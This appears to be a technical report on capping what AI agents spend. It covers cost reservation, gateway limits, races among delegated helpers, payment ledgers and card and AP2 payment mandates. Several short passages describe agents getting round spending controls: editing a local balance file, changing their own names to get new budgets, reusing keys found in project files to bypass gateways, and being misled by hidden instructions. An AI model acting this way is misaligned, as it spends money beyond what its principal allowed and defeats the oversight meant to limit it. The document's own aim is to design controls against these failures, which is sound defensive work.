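If the agent then asks for another call of the same size, the software refuses it before anything reaches the model, because the call could cost up to 50 cents and only 44 remain. The refusal may well be unnecessary, since the call would probably have cost about 36 cents. The agent can try again with a shorter answer, because the 14 cents left after paying 30 for the notes would cover 5,600 tokens. A counter that only checked whether any money was left would have accepted the original request and risked going up to 6 cents over.

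### What makes the limit firm

The software keeps one equation true throughout the task:

settled charges + open reservations + balance = budget

The check never lets the balance fall below zero, so if no charge exceeds its reservation, the settled charges can't exceed the budget. Khan gives a short proof along these lines for his own budgeting tool and describes it as bookkeeping, but meeting the proof's assumptions is harder.

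Every paid action has to pass through the check. If the software counts model calls but not the database records the agent buys with a saved card, the agent can stay within its model budget and still overspend on the survey.

The estimate also has to be a real maximum. Khan's tool estimates the number of input tokens from the text's length in bytes, since a token normally covers at least one byte. Even that can be too low, because a provider may add text after the customer sends the request, such as longer descriptions of the agent's tools. For Anthropic's models, the worst shortfall Khan saw was a factor of 1.88, so his tool doubles its estimate, which leaves a margin of only about 6% over that case. In one of his comparisons, checking before every call with a cruder estimator still let spending reach 168% of the cap on an Anthropic model and 153% on a Llama model.

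The agent must not be able to change the balance. If the balance is stored in a file on the agent's computer, a coding agent that reaches the limit might treat it as another obstacle to fix and edit the file. Khan's tool has a similar weakness, because any code that can call its function for creating budgets can give itself a new budget.

A separate server is safer, but it has to identify whose request it is checking. When Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, introduced spending limits, it warned that its gateway accepts whatever user or agent name the customer's software sends. An agent that chooses its own name could therefore get a new budget by changing it. Cloudflare now adds a verified user ID to requests from people who sign in through its access service, but not to requests that programs make with service tokens.

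Settlement depends on accurate usage figures. If a provider reports too few tokens, the software returns too much money to the balance. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a two-cent cap, and none went over when the reports were accurate. When the reports showed half the true usage, 666 sessions went over, and the mean overshoot was 13.9% of the cap. When they showed a fifth, every session went over, by a mean of 137.9%. In a matched run, correcting the balance against the provider's bill after every three calls cut the mean overshoot to 22.9%, but real billing data often arrives too late for that. The software could instead keep every reservation in full. Under-reporting would then do no harm, but the recorded balance would reach zero long before the agent had spent the budget.

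### Khan's tests with a single agent

Khan gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 a two-cent cap and a task that made it retry failed steps. His tool stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, while each of five existing controls went over it in all 30. Three of the five count steps instead of money, so they can't be expected to hold a dollar limit, but Khan included them because developers use them that way. The other two are a fairer comparison because they track cost. They add it up after each call, so they let through the call that crosses the limit and block the next one.

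The controls differed widely in how much overspending they allowed, which the scores don't show. In a similar test with a cap of $0.0054 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two that count money let spending reach 168% of the cap, whereas one of the step counters let it reach 1,395%. On GPT-4o mini, the two money counters let it reach only 105% and 116%. An agent that makes one call at a time and has a $100 budget would usually go over by cents, or perhaps a few dollars. Even a check after each call is a big improvement over a billing cap that acts hours late.

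The 30 runs are also weaker evidence than they look, because Khan set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. Each run therefore nearly repeated the one before, and he accepts that a cautious reader would count each set of 30 as one observation. He relies instead on 160 live runs with two models at four temperatures between 0 and 1. No run exceeded the cap or blocked a call that should have gone ahead.

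The compiler checks, the most elaborate part of Khan's tool, made no difference in these tests. The tool is a library for the programming language Rust, and it makes the compiler reject any program that copies a budget or spends the same money twice. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimate also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. Agent Contracts, a framework by Ye and Tan that also refuses calls in advance, matched both in another comparison. A developer with one agent therefore needs little more than a sound cost estimate and a subtraction before each call. Khan bases his case for the compiler checks on programs in which several agents share a budget.

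A tool can also stay within a cap by blocking all work. With the cap of $0.0054, Khan's tool blocked even the first call to Haiku 4.5 because the amount it tried to reserve was larger than the cap. In separate runs without a cap, the same model stopped by itself after three steps, having spent only 66% of $0.0054, so the cap would have been enough if the task was the same.

### The price of a safe estimate

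By default, Khan's tool reserves four to six times what a call actually costs. Over 5,190 calls, the mean ratio of reservation to cost was 6.2 and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls had very large reservations. Counting bytes instead of tokens is probably a major cause, since a token of ordinary English text covers about four bytes.

Khan also tried the tool in Rig, a Rust framework for building agents. With a cap of five cents, it allowed 22 of 40 tasks, refused 18 and spent $0.0404. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost of about $0.0018. But at the over-reservation Khan reports for this trial, the tool was setting aside about a cent for each task, slightly more than it had left.

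An agent that makes one call at a time may leave some of its budget unused, but always less than the amount of one reservation. If each reservation is $2, an agent with $100 can spend at least $98 before the first refusal. In the Rig trial, 19% of the cap went unused, but only because the cap was so small.

Better estimates reduce the waste. An adaptive version of Khan's estimator lowers the median reservation to 2.11 times the charge without slowing the agent down. Counting the tokens exactly lowers it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the charge, but each count took 0.94 to 1.75 seconds on average, which would add roughly 16 to 29 minutes over 1,000 calls.

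Exact counting improves only the estimate of the input. The worked example assumed an exact count, but the reservation was still 1.4 times the charge because the answer was much shorter than its limit. Khan's near-perfect ratio probably depends on answers that came close to their limits or cost little compared with the input. An agent could avoid nearly all of the delay by using the quick estimate and counting exactly only when that estimate would lead to a refusal.

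### Charges with no obvious maximum

Many models now work through a problem in text that the customer pays for but never sees. Khan puts these hidden reasoning tokens at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. If the limit on the answer's length doesn't include them, the call can cost more than the estimate. In the worked example, 20,000 hidden tokens would add 50 cents, bringing the call to 86 cents. The agent had only 80 cents, so the call would pass the check and still put the agent 6 cents over budget.

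Khan writes that all reasoning models from the major providers have this problem. That may be too broad, because some output limits cover the reasoning and the answer together. The maximum then holds, although the model may use up its allowance before it answers. Whoever sets up the check needs to find out which kind of limit the model has.

Some providers also let customers cap reasoning tokens separately, and the software can reserve money for those too. At $15 per million tokens, a cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to the reservation. Khan's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a unit error. A setting such as "low effort" is less useful because it doesn't specify a number of tokens to reserve for.

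A rented machine has no maximum price until somebody sets a time limit. With a limit of three hours at $2 an hour, the software can reserve $6 plus the cost of storage and other extras. Something other than the agent has to switch the machine off when the time is up, because the agent may have crashed. An agent that needs longer can ask for another hour, and the software reserves the price of that hour before extending the rental.

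A check before every charge would have stopped the DN42 agent early. Its equipment cost about $270 an hour on average, so a $100 budget would not have covered a one-hour reservation for all of it.

Purchases at a fixed price need no estimate. For example, an agent that buys database records at $1 each can limit each request to 50 records and reserve $50 for it.

### What four gateways do

Several companies offer gateways with spending limits, so developers don't have to build the check themselves. But most of these gateways compare the limit only with past spending.

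Anthropic's Claude apps gateway checks a developer's total spending before each request and adds the new cost after the response. A developer who has spent $99.99 of a $100 cap can therefore start one more call of any size. Cloudflare's AI Gateway does the same, and Cloudflare warns that a burst of requests can briefly exceed the limit. Microsoft's Azure API Management can estimate the size of the input in advance but not the length of the answer, so a call can exceed its limit too.

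LiteLLM, a gateway that companies can run on their own servers, is the exception. In Khan's tests, it checked costs after each call and was one of the controls that allowed overspending. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* now describes the full cycle as the default. The gateway estimates a request's maximum cost, reserves that amount or refuses the request if the budget is too small, and settles the actual cost afterwards.

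| Gateway | What it counts | When it refuses | If the counter is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps gateway | Estimated dollars per developer | After spending passes the cap | Allows requests, unless the customer chooses otherwise |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Estimated dollars by model, provider or a label such as an agent's name | After spending reaches the limit | Not stated |
| LiteLLM | Estimated dollars per key, user, team or agent session, among others | Before the limit, if it can estimate the cost | May rely on an outdated total, unless the customer chooses strict checks |
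| Azure API Management | Tokens per minute or over a longer period | After token use passes the limit | Not stated |

A token limit is a poor substitute for a budget. At the prices in the worked example, a million input tokens cost $5, while a million output tokens cost $25. Azure API Management also keeps a separate count in each region, so a customer with gateways in three regions and a quota of one million tokens could use three million.

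LiteLLM's reservations have problems too. If a request doesn't limit the length of the answer, LiteLLM assumes the longest answer the model allows. For a model that can write 128,000 tokens at $25 per million, it reserves $3.20, so an agent with $3 left couldn't ask even a one-line question. LiteLLM cannot reserve anything for some image and audio services that don't charge by the token. It also can't price a batch job in advance, because it receives only a reference to a file of requests. It releases the reservation once the provider has accepted the job and records the real cost when the job finishes, so an agent with 50 cents left could apparently submit a batch that costs $500.

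Two of the gateways come close to a budget for each task. LiteLLM can cap a single agent session, for instance at $5 and 25 steps, if the agent's calls carry a session identifier. It returns an error once a session has exceeded its cap, so it may not reserve money for sessions in advance. A Cloudflare customer could label each request with its task's name and give each task a separate budget, but the budget would renew each day, week or month. In both cases, the customer must ensure that the agent can't change the identifier or label. Anthropic's gateway has no equivalent, and even its caps for groups apply to each member separately.

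Operators also have to decide what happens when the gateway can't read its counter. By default, Anthropic's gateway waits two seconds for the database and then lets the request through, so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. LiteLLM normally reads a fast temporary counter, which may show an old, lower total after a restart, so it checks a suspiciously low total against the main database. Under its strict setting, it checks the database routinely and refuses requests when it can't verify the total in either place. If the customer never connected a database, LiteLLM doesn't enforce its overall limit, and the only sign is a warning in the startup log.

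A gateway that lets requests through while the counter is down gives no more protection than a billing alert. A team of programmers may accept that risk to keep working, but refusing requests seems the better default for agents that run overnight with nobody watching.

LiteLLM and Cloudflare can also send requests to a cheaper model once the agent has used up the budget for its first choice. The agent can then keep working, but it also keeps spending. LiteLLM treats a substitute model without its own budget as unlimited. If a faulty agent spends $6 a minute and moves to a model at a tenth of the price, it still spends $864 a day.

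### Bypass, refusals and waste

A gateway can refuse only the requests it receives. If the agent also has an ordinary OpenAI key, it can call OpenAI directly, and some coding agents reportedly reuse keys they find in a project's files. The customer can guard against this by keeping the provider's key on the gateway and giving the agent a credential that works only there. Anthropic's gateway normally works this way, forwarding every developer's requests under one shared provider credential. Blocking direct connections from the agent's computer to the provider adds protection.

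These measures work for model calls but not for the other things an agent can buy. The DN42 agent rented its machines with an AWS credential, so a language-model gateway would have counted only the cost of running the agent. To hold the battery survey to $100, the principal would need the same check in front of the search engine, the database and the cloud provider, all drawing on one balance. Khan recommends also keeping the providers' own caps, which may act late but still apply if an agent goes around the gateway.

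Refusing a charge can waste the money the agent has already spent. Suppose the battery survey has cost $97 when the software refuses the call that would write the final report. The principal has paid nearly the full price and has no report. The software could avoid this by setting aside $5 for the report at the start and ending the research at $95. It could also tell the agent how much is left. Claude Code already warns developers when they pass 75% and 95% of their cap, but if the agent is unattended, the warning would have to go to the agent.

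When payments are useful only together, the software should reserve the total before the agent makes any of them. For example, an agent importing a sample battery may have to pay both a carrier and a customs broker. If it pays the carrier and then reaches its limit, the battery could be stuck at the border. A spending limit should never block a request to switch off a rented machine, since that request costs nothing and stops further charges.

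The agent's program also has to recognise a refusal, so that it doesn't keep sending the same request. Anthropic's gateway labels the refusal as a billing error and includes an instruction not to retry.

Even a limit that always holds doesn't stop an agent from wasting money within it. With an enforced budget of $100, the accounting agent could still have made about 30 calls on a record it couldn't repair, so a limit on retries is useful too.

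The size of the budget matters as well. A team that is tired of interruptions might give every task $1,000, ten times what most tasks need. The check would hold that limit just as reliably, but each faulty agent could waste ten times as much before the first refusal.

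## What happens to a budget when agents delegate to other agents?

Subtracting each charge in advance works for one agent, but agents that share a balance can still overspend if they check it at the same time, as happened with Peng's competing transfers. Suppose the battery survey has $10 left, and the German and French helpers both read that balance before either makes a $10 call. Both calls go ahead, and the principal pays $20. If each helper subtracts its $10 from the $10 it read and saves the result, the recorded balance is $0, which looks correct.

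Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on timing. Agents leave a lot of time for it to happen. A model may take many seconds to answer, and if the program records the cost only afterwards, every other helper sees the old balance in the meantime. As long as each helper has only one call open at a time and none overwrites another's record, the damage has a limit:

overshoot ≤ (number of helpers − 1) × highest price of a call

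With five helpers and $2 calls, the overshoot is at most $8, but it could reach $398 with 200 helpers, nearly four times the survey's whole budget.

The solution is to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that no other helper can interrupt. A database can do this with one command that subtracts $10 only if the balance is at least $10. The helper whose command arrives first gets the money, and the database refuses the second because the balance is now $0. The helpers can still work in parallel, since each one holds up the others only while it reserves the money, not while the model writes its answer.

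### The forgotten lock

Khan's catalogue of overruns has 11 rows involving fan-out. He also reproduced the race on a small scale in what he calls the forgetful-operator experiment, named after the programmer who forgets to protect the shared balance. In each run, three helpers sent calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. In the main versions, a call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the programs that reserved money in advance set aside 31 thousandths. The usual budget was 60 thousandths, enough for two calls but not three.

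Some versions used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check and change the balance. Others gave each agent a separate share of the budget.

| Program | Budget (thousandths of a cent) | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared balance, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared balance, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
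| Rust, separate shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The program without a lock went over budget every time, and none of the four alternatives did. (Khan counts three alternatives in his abstract but lists four in his results.) The locked Rust program spent little because its prompt was much shorter.

The locked programs were stricter than necessary. Two reservations of 31 total 62, which exceeded the budget, so they refused the second helper even though two calls would have cost only 46. After the first Python call settled, 37 was left, enough for another reservation. A helper should therefore wait for open reservations to settle before it gives up.

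Khan also varied the budget and found that the unlocked program overspent only when the budget was below 69, the price of all three calls. A developer who tested it with a budget of 100 would have seen nothing wrong. The fault might first appear in a long job, when the money is nearly gone and several helpers are still working.

The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan again set the model's temperature to zero. They show that the race happens under these conditions, but not how often working programmers forget the lock.

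### Budgets that a program cannot copy

A programming language can also catch this mistake before the program runs. Rust's compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer, rejects code that breaks the language's ownership rules. In most languages a balance is an ordinary number that any part of the program can copy, but in Khan's Rust library, a parent that hands a budget to a helper no longer has it.

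Each operation on a budget uses up the old value. Spending $2 from a $60 budget destroys the $60 value and returns one worth $58. Splitting it between two helpers destroys the original and returns two smaller budgets that add up to $60. Khan tried to write the race in Rust in three ways:

1. The program gives the same budget to two helpers. The compiler objects that the first helper already has it.
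2. The program makes a copy for the second helper. The compiler objects that budgets have no copying operation.
3. The program splits the budget and then spends from the original. The compiler objects that the original no longer exists.

None of the three programs compiled, so none could spend anything. Computer scientists call a budget of this kind an affine value, which a program may use at most once. A program can still lose a budget by accident, but that only leaves money unspent.

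The program checks the amounts by ordinary subtraction as it runs, and that check relies on the same cost estimates as any other check before a charge. The compiler doesn't check the amounts, but if a programmer forgets the lock, it reports an error before the program can run and spend money. Khan also tested the library in Rig, the Rust agent framework, with four helpers working at the same time, and they spent $0.0400 of a $0.05 budget.

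This protection covers only code inside one Rust program. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, and his Python version can detect a reused budget only while the program is running. A compiler also can't check a helper that runs on another company's computer. For work spread over several machines, Khan recommends a shared quota service.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

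A helper at another company needs a way to prove what the principal has allowed it to do. One option is a token whose permissions each agent can restrict further, but never expand, before passing it on. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a preprint on the Agent Identity Protocol, describes a token built from a chain of signed blocks. The principal's system signs the first block, which lists the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the number of times agents may delegate. Each agent that delegates adds another block.

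In Prakash's example, a person's system issues a token that is valid for 30 minutes and allows search and email with a budget of $5. The coordinating agent passes it to a specialist and adds a block that removes email and lowers the budget to $1. When the specialist calls a search service, the service checks every signature and confirms that no block allows more than the one before it. If the specialist had added a block raising its budget to $2, the service would have rejected the token.

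The service can do all this in less than a millisecond, without contacting whoever issued the token. Prakash tried 100 times to expand a token by adding tools, raising its budget or extending its expiry time, and his software rejected every attempt. It also rejected all 600 of his attempts at six kinds of attack, including forged and expired tokens. None of the six tested whether several valid tokens could together overspend a budget.

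When an agent delegates, its helpers can together spend more than its own budget, because the budget in each token limits only that token. An agent with $100 can give each of five helpers a $100 token. Every token is valid and no helper has a larger budget than its parent, yet the helpers can spend $500 in total. By default, the protocol allows three levels of delegation. If every agent started five helpers at each level, each with a $100 token, the 155 helpers could spend $15,500.

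The protocol doesn't enforce even a single token's budget across multiple calls. The service checks that the stated budget isn't negative, but it doesn't add up earlier charges. A helper with a $100 token could make 20 calls at $10 each, spending $200, unless other software kept count. An agent can add a final block reporting what it spent, but the block is optional, and by default nobody verifies the figure.

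### Shares that add up

To divide a budget correctly, the parent must give out no more than it has. If b₁ to bₙ are the helpers' shares, the rule is:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ parent's budget

The parent's own spending has to come out of the same budget. If the research agent gives each of its five helpers $18, it keeps $10 for itself. A helper that starts two agents of its own with $7 each keeps $4. However many levels there are, every share comes out of the original $100.

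A service that receives one helper's token cannot check this rule, because it has only that helper's chain, not the other four tokens. A record-keeper has to subtract each share as it goes out, in the same indivisible step as a reservation, or the parent could promise the same $18 twice. The agent itself should not keep this record. Under Prakash's protocol, a confused agent can sign five $100 tokens without asking anyone. In Zhu and Wang's proposed system, agents can request money, but only separate, trusted software can create or move it.

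Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts applies the allocation rule at every level of delegation. Zhu and Wang write that it reported no violations in a test with three agents working on 50 topics. They add that its monitor checks spending between actions, so one call can exceed the budget before anyone knows what the call cost. Agent Contracts can also refuse calls in advance, but Khan notes that this helps only if the developer uses the option for every call.

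An IETF draft on transaction tokens for agents would help a company find out whose task caused a charge. When a request passes through a chain of agents and services, the token records on whose behalf the work began and which agent is acting. But Prakash says the draft has no rules for narrowing a token as it is passed on, and Zhu and Wang say it specifies neither a running balance nor who owns a share of one. They describe the draft as an individual submission, so it isn't an agreed standard.

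### The payment that completes late

A lost message can cause overspending even when the budget is perfectly divided into shares. Zhu and Wang show this with two helpers and permission for two payments. If each payment is $50, the budget is $100 and each helper has a $50 share.

| Event | Balance on record | Payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Helper B makes its payment | $50 | 1 |
| Helper A reserves $50 and sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost | $0 | 1, with A's outcome unknown |
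| The controlling software stops waiting, assumes A has failed and returns its $50 | $50 | 1, with A's outcome unknown |
| Helper B receives the returned $50 and makes another payment | $0 | 2 |
| A's original payment completes | $0 | 3 |

The principal has paid $150. The shares never added up to more than $100, and each helper spent only money recorded as its own. The mistake was returning A's $50 because no reply had arrived.

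However long the controlling software waits for a reply, it can't distinguish a request that never arrived from one that succeeded but whose reply is delayed. A longer wait makes the software less likely to mistake one for the other, but it also keeps the money tied up.

Many payment services let a customer attach a unique key to a request, so that sending it again doesn't cause another charge. That would protect A if it retried its own payment. But B's new payment is a separate request with a different key, so this check wouldn't block it. Reversing one of the payments might recover the money, but the reversal could fail or incur a fee, and the principal would still have spent more than the limit for a while.

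### Keeping uncertain money reserved

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to treat money as spent from the moment a request might have gone out. Before a helper sends a payment request, its ledger moves the reserved money into a separate category, which they call quarantine. A missing reply never releases it. The money leaves quarantine in one of three ways:

1. The gateway confirms the payment. The ledger records the actual charge and returns the rest of the reservation.
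2. The gateway proves that it never accepted the request and never will. The ledger returns the full amount.
3. Nobody can find out what happened, and an administrator writes the money off. No agent can spend it again.

To prove that a request will never succeed, the gateway has to reject any copy still travelling through the network. Zhu and Wang do this with what they call a fence. They give each share a generation number, and when a helper disappears, the controlling software raises the number and the gateway refuses new requests that carry the old one. A payment that the gateway accepted before then can still complete, so its money stays in quarantine until a receipt arrives.

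In the example, A's $50 would remain in quarantine after the reply got lost. B would ask for another $50, and the software would reject the request. When A's payment completed late, the total would be $100, the principal's limit.

The order of the steps matters because a computer can crash between any two of them. If the helper crashes after the ledger has moved the money but before the request goes out, $50 sits idle until the gateway confirms that nothing arrived. If the helper sent the request first, a crash could leave a real payment with no money set aside for it. Zhu and Wang therefore have the ledger move the money first and accept that some may sit idle.

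They express the result as two conservation rules. Ledger conservation means that every dollar is always in exactly one place:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is on its way from one agent to another, and neither can spend it. Reserved money belongs to a request that hasn't gone out yet. Committed money has paid for something, and forfeited money has been written off. Partway through a $100 task, the amounts might be:

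$35 + $10 + $5 + $20 + $28 + $2 = $100

Effect conservation connects the ledger to what happens outside it. An effect is anything the agents do that uses up the budget, such as a payment. In Zhu and Wang's notation:

∀ι ∈ Obs, ∃! o : Covered(ι, o), and Exposure ≤ B

Here ι (iota) is an effect that the gateway has recorded, Obs is the set of all such effects, and o is an operation for which the ledger set money aside. ∀ means "for every" and ∃! means "there is exactly one". So exactly one operation must cover each payment, and no operation may cover two. Exposure is the actual cost of the settled payments plus the maximum cost of any that remain uncertain or have been written off, and it may not exceed the budget B. In the example above, exposure is $28 + $20 + $2, or $50.

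The three-payment failure satisfied ledger conservation but violated effect conservation, which shows why both rules are necessary. After B's second payment, the ledger recorded $100 committed and nothing available, so it balanced. It still balanced when A's payment completed, because it had no entry for a third payment.

An agent can also count the same money twice when helpers report what is left. Say two helpers each tell a reviewing agent that $20 remains, and both mean the same $20. If the reviewer adds the reports together, its budget includes $20 that doesn't exist. Zhu and Wang prevent this by tracking units of money as if they had serial numbers, so the software can merge two shares only if they have no unit in common. A share can also cover several resources, such as $40 and six calls, and an agent can't exchange one for the other without separate permission.

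### When helpers lose contact

All this requires helpers to exchange messages, which they can't always do. Zhu and Wang prove that two helpers that have lost contact cannot both keep spending from a shared remainder without risking going over the limit. Suppose $10 remains, and a network fault cuts off the German and French helpers from each other and from the central record. If both keep spending, they could together spend more than $10.

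1. If only the German helper needs $10, a system that keeps cut-off helpers working must let it spend.
2. If only the French helper needs $10, the same system must let that helper spend.
3. If both need $10, each has exactly the information it had when it was the only one asking. Both spend, and the total is $20.

Deciding at random makes the double payment less likely but can't rule it out. Giving the $10 to one helper before contact fails prevents the double payment. That helper can then spend the money safely, and the other has to stop.

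However, separate shares leave money idle. If the research agent has $100, might need up to 20 helpers, and can't adjust their shares later, it can give each only $5. If it then starts only five, $75 goes unused. In an extreme case from Khan's experiment, a budget of 60 split three ways gave each helper 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none of them could make a call, while a shared balance of 60 paid for one call.

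Splitting a budget can also leave small amounts unspent. If each call requires a $2 reservation, a helper with $1.99 left can't make another call. Five separate shares could leave $9.95 unspent, whereas a single shared balance would leave at most $1.99.

A compromise is to start with small shares and refill them. The research agent could give each helper $10 and keep $50 for those that need more. A helper that loses contact can then finish $10 of work before it stops, and it ties up at most $10. Smaller shares would tie up less money, but helpers would have to ask for refills more often and would stop sooner when the network failed.

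The problem doesn't arise if every paid request goes through one gateway that also holds the balance, because a helper that can't reach the gateway can't pay. Separate shares become useful when there are several gateways, for instance at different companies or in different regions. A customer of Microsoft's Azure API Management, which counts tokens separately in each region, could divide a quota of 900,000 tokens into three regional quotas of 300,000. Total use would then stay within the quota even if the regions never communicated, but a busy region couldn't use another's spare tokens.

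### What the proofs and tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove that, in an idealised system, the conservation rules hold after every step, including crashes, lost replies and repeated messages, if nine assumptions are true. A company that builds the system has to show separately that its software follows the idealised steps. Zhu and Wang haven't fully done this for their own prototype.

Zhu and Wang also used a model checker, a program that works through every state a small system can reach. It explored all 16,592 states of a model with two agents and two units of budget and found no violation. When they changed the rules so that a timeout returned the money, the checker soon found a sequence in which there was no money to cover a late payment. A smaller model, which tested how agents divide and merge shares, also had no violations until they weakened the checks on merging and four units of budget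 turned into eight. Checking every state of a small model is a good way to find design errors, but it doesn't show that larger systems are safe.

Zhu and Wang ran the crash tests on working software, with one program for the ledger and another for the gateway, each keeping a database on disk. They killed these programs nine times, at moments when a crash could cause errors. A separate checking program found no violation in any of the ten planned scenarios, and it caught the overspending in a version that returned money after a timeout. But the tests used scripted events instead of language models, and no outside company charged for anything. The prototype also didn't move shares between separate databases or merge them, so only the proofs and the small models cover those steps.

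The most demanding assumption is a gateway that everyone can trust. It must receive every paid request, recognise repeats, refuse requests from behind a fence and report outcomes truthfully. It must also keep each charge below the maximum the helper reserved. If an agent can pay without the gateway, using a saved card or another key, effect conservation no longer covers that spending. If a provider can charge more than the agreed maximum, for example for hidden reasoning tokens, Zhu and Wang say their system can't guarantee a limit for that provider.

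The gateway's full guarantee also depends on the services behind it, which must later confirm what happened to any request and be able to reject old ones. If a service only issues receipts, a lost receipt may leave the money in quarantine permanently. That is still safe, but a task with many lost receipts could run out of budget with much of its money unspent. If the agent is the only source for what it spent, the ledger can be consistent but wrong.

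### Which scheme solves which problem

The overlap rule in *Bounded Agents* suits permissions because several agents can share them without using them up. If the rule were applied to money, each helper would get the lower of two spending limits, but five helpers could still have $100 each and spend $500 in total.

CapLease, another recent system, addresses some of the same failures as Zhu and Wang's system. They say it keeps a lasting record of how much of a permission an agent has used, through retries, simultaneous use, delegation and crashes. It also requires the receiving service to recognise repeated requests. According to their comparison, it doesn't cover moving shares between agents that have lost contact, or merging shares from several branches. Zhu and Wang have an interest in finding gaps in earlier systems, so their account may understate what CapLease can do.

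| Scheme | What it handles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Agents* | Helpers gaining actions that their parent lacks | Its overlap rule doesn't divide money |
| Prakash's tokens | Helpers raising their own ceilings | Adding up the charges and the ceilings |
| Khan's Rust library | Copied budgets and races inside one program | Helpers in other programs |
| Agent Contracts | Shares that exceed the parent's budget | Lost replies and late payments |
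| CapLease | Retries and crashes | Lost contact between agents, and merging shares |
| Zhu and Wang | All of these money problems, under their assumptions | Payments outside the gateway, and idle money |

The battery survey probably doesn't need the most elaborate of these. One company runs all six agents, so they can share a locked balance at a single gateway without dividing the $100 in advance. The company would still need the rule against returning money after a timeout. If a helper orders $20 of records and the database vendor's reply gets lost, the $20 should stay deducted from the shared balance unless the vendor confirms that the order didn't go through.

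## Do spending limits on cards, wallets and agent payment systems close the gap?

Spending limits are easier to enforce on cards and wallets than on metered services, because whoever holds the money can refuse a payment before it leaves the account. When an agent buys a train ticket by card, the railway's payment processor sends the amount to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer compares the amount with the card's remaining limit and approves or declines the payment within seconds. If it declines, the agent gets no ticket and the principal owes nothing.

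The issuer also sees the charges from every merchant that bills the card. One card with a $100 limit could cap combined spending on the search engine and the database vendor in the battery survey, provided both take payment in advance. A spending limit on an API key can't do this because each provider counts only its own charges.

### Card limits and later charges

A company can give an agent a virtual card, a card number with no plastic card, instead of its main card. Depending on the issuer, the company can set a maximum per payment, a total limit, an expiry date and the merchants that may charge the card. A single-use card stops working after one payment, so a thief who later copies the number from the agent's settings can't use it. But an agent that makes 30 small purchases would need 30 such cards, and their limits add up just as the caps on separate keys do.

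Most card payments have two stages, which resemble a reservation and a settlement. Authorisation sets the money aside, and capture, when the merchant collects it, may follow days later. The difference is that the authorised amount isn't always a maximum. Suppose an agent books a trip with a card limited to $300:

| Event | Amount | Left on the card |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel authorises two nights | $240 | $60 |
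| The agent buys a train ticket | $55 | $5 |
| The hotel's final bill includes a late checkout | $275 instead of $240 | −$30 |

The issuer could decline a request for the extra $35, but the guest has already used the room and still owes the hotel. In some trades, such as restaurants where customers add a tip, card rules let the merchant collect somewhat more than the authorised amount. A principal who wants a firm limit should leave a margin below it or use the card only for purchases whose price is already final.

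Subscriptions cause a similar problem over a longer period. If the research agent takes out a $20-a-month data subscription, the survey uses only $20 of its $100 budget, but the principal pays $240 over a year. Closing the card at the end of the task would block the next payment, but the contract may still require it. It is safer to reserve the price of the whole minimum term before the agent signs up.

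### What the user signs in Google's protocol

A card issuer usually sees the merchant and the amount, but not what the user asked for. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that information. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two signed documents called mandates. The merchant uses the checkout mandate to learn what the agent may buy. The credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the user's card, uses the payment mandate to learn how the agent may pay.

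A user who is present sees the final basket and price and approves them. The approval takes place on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. A user who will be absent approves "open" mandates in advance, which contain conditions instead of a final basket. The agent later completes the purchase as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the contents and price.
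2. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key, which the user's open mandates name.
3. The wallet checks the signatures and compares the payment with the user's conditions. If everything fits, it issues a payment token for that purchase.
4. The merchant checks the basket against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks the token before taking the money.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase in which the user sets a $200 limit and names one shoe and one shop. The agent has an hour to buy the shoe, which costs $199. If a merchant isn't sure that an order meets the conditions, it can return an error and bring the user back to confirm.

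Under one of the protocol's two trust models, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's approval and then signs with its own key instead of the user. Wallets and merchants have to trust that company to ask the user properly and to keep the signing key away from the agent.

The mandates also protect a purchase only where the business and the agent's platform both support them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, activates them only if both list them among their capabilities, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. An agent that can also type a card number into an ordinary checkout page can spend outside the mandate.

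### A budget that somebody has to count

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a range for the amount of a single payment and, if the agent may reuse the mandate, a total budget. The verifier checks the budget by adding the new payment to earlier ones under the mandate. The protocol can therefore express a $100 task budget, which OAuth scopes cannot. However, the budget and the limit on the number of payments are both optional. If a user allows payments of up to $50, permits reuse on demand and sets neither limit, the agent can make any number of $50 payments until the mandate expires.

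Someone also has to track total spending, but the definition of the budget doesn't name a single record-keeper. The wallet must check the user's conditions, as must the card network if one is involved. However, one mandate can allow several payment methods, such as a card in one wallet and a bank account in another. Each wallet might then count only the payments it handles, and the agent could spend $100 through each.

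AP2 also requires the verifier to add a payment to the total only after approving it, so two simultaneous purchases can both be approved before either is counted, unless the verifier approves and records each payment in one step. The protocol's main defence is a rule that the agent must not sign an overlapping purchase under the same mandate until a receipt shows that the earlier attempt failed. Wallets, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to.

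That rule seems weak in the case it is meant for, when hidden instructions have misled the agent. AP2 suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each purchase before signing it with the agent's key. The language model then can't sign anything by itself or alter the receipts.

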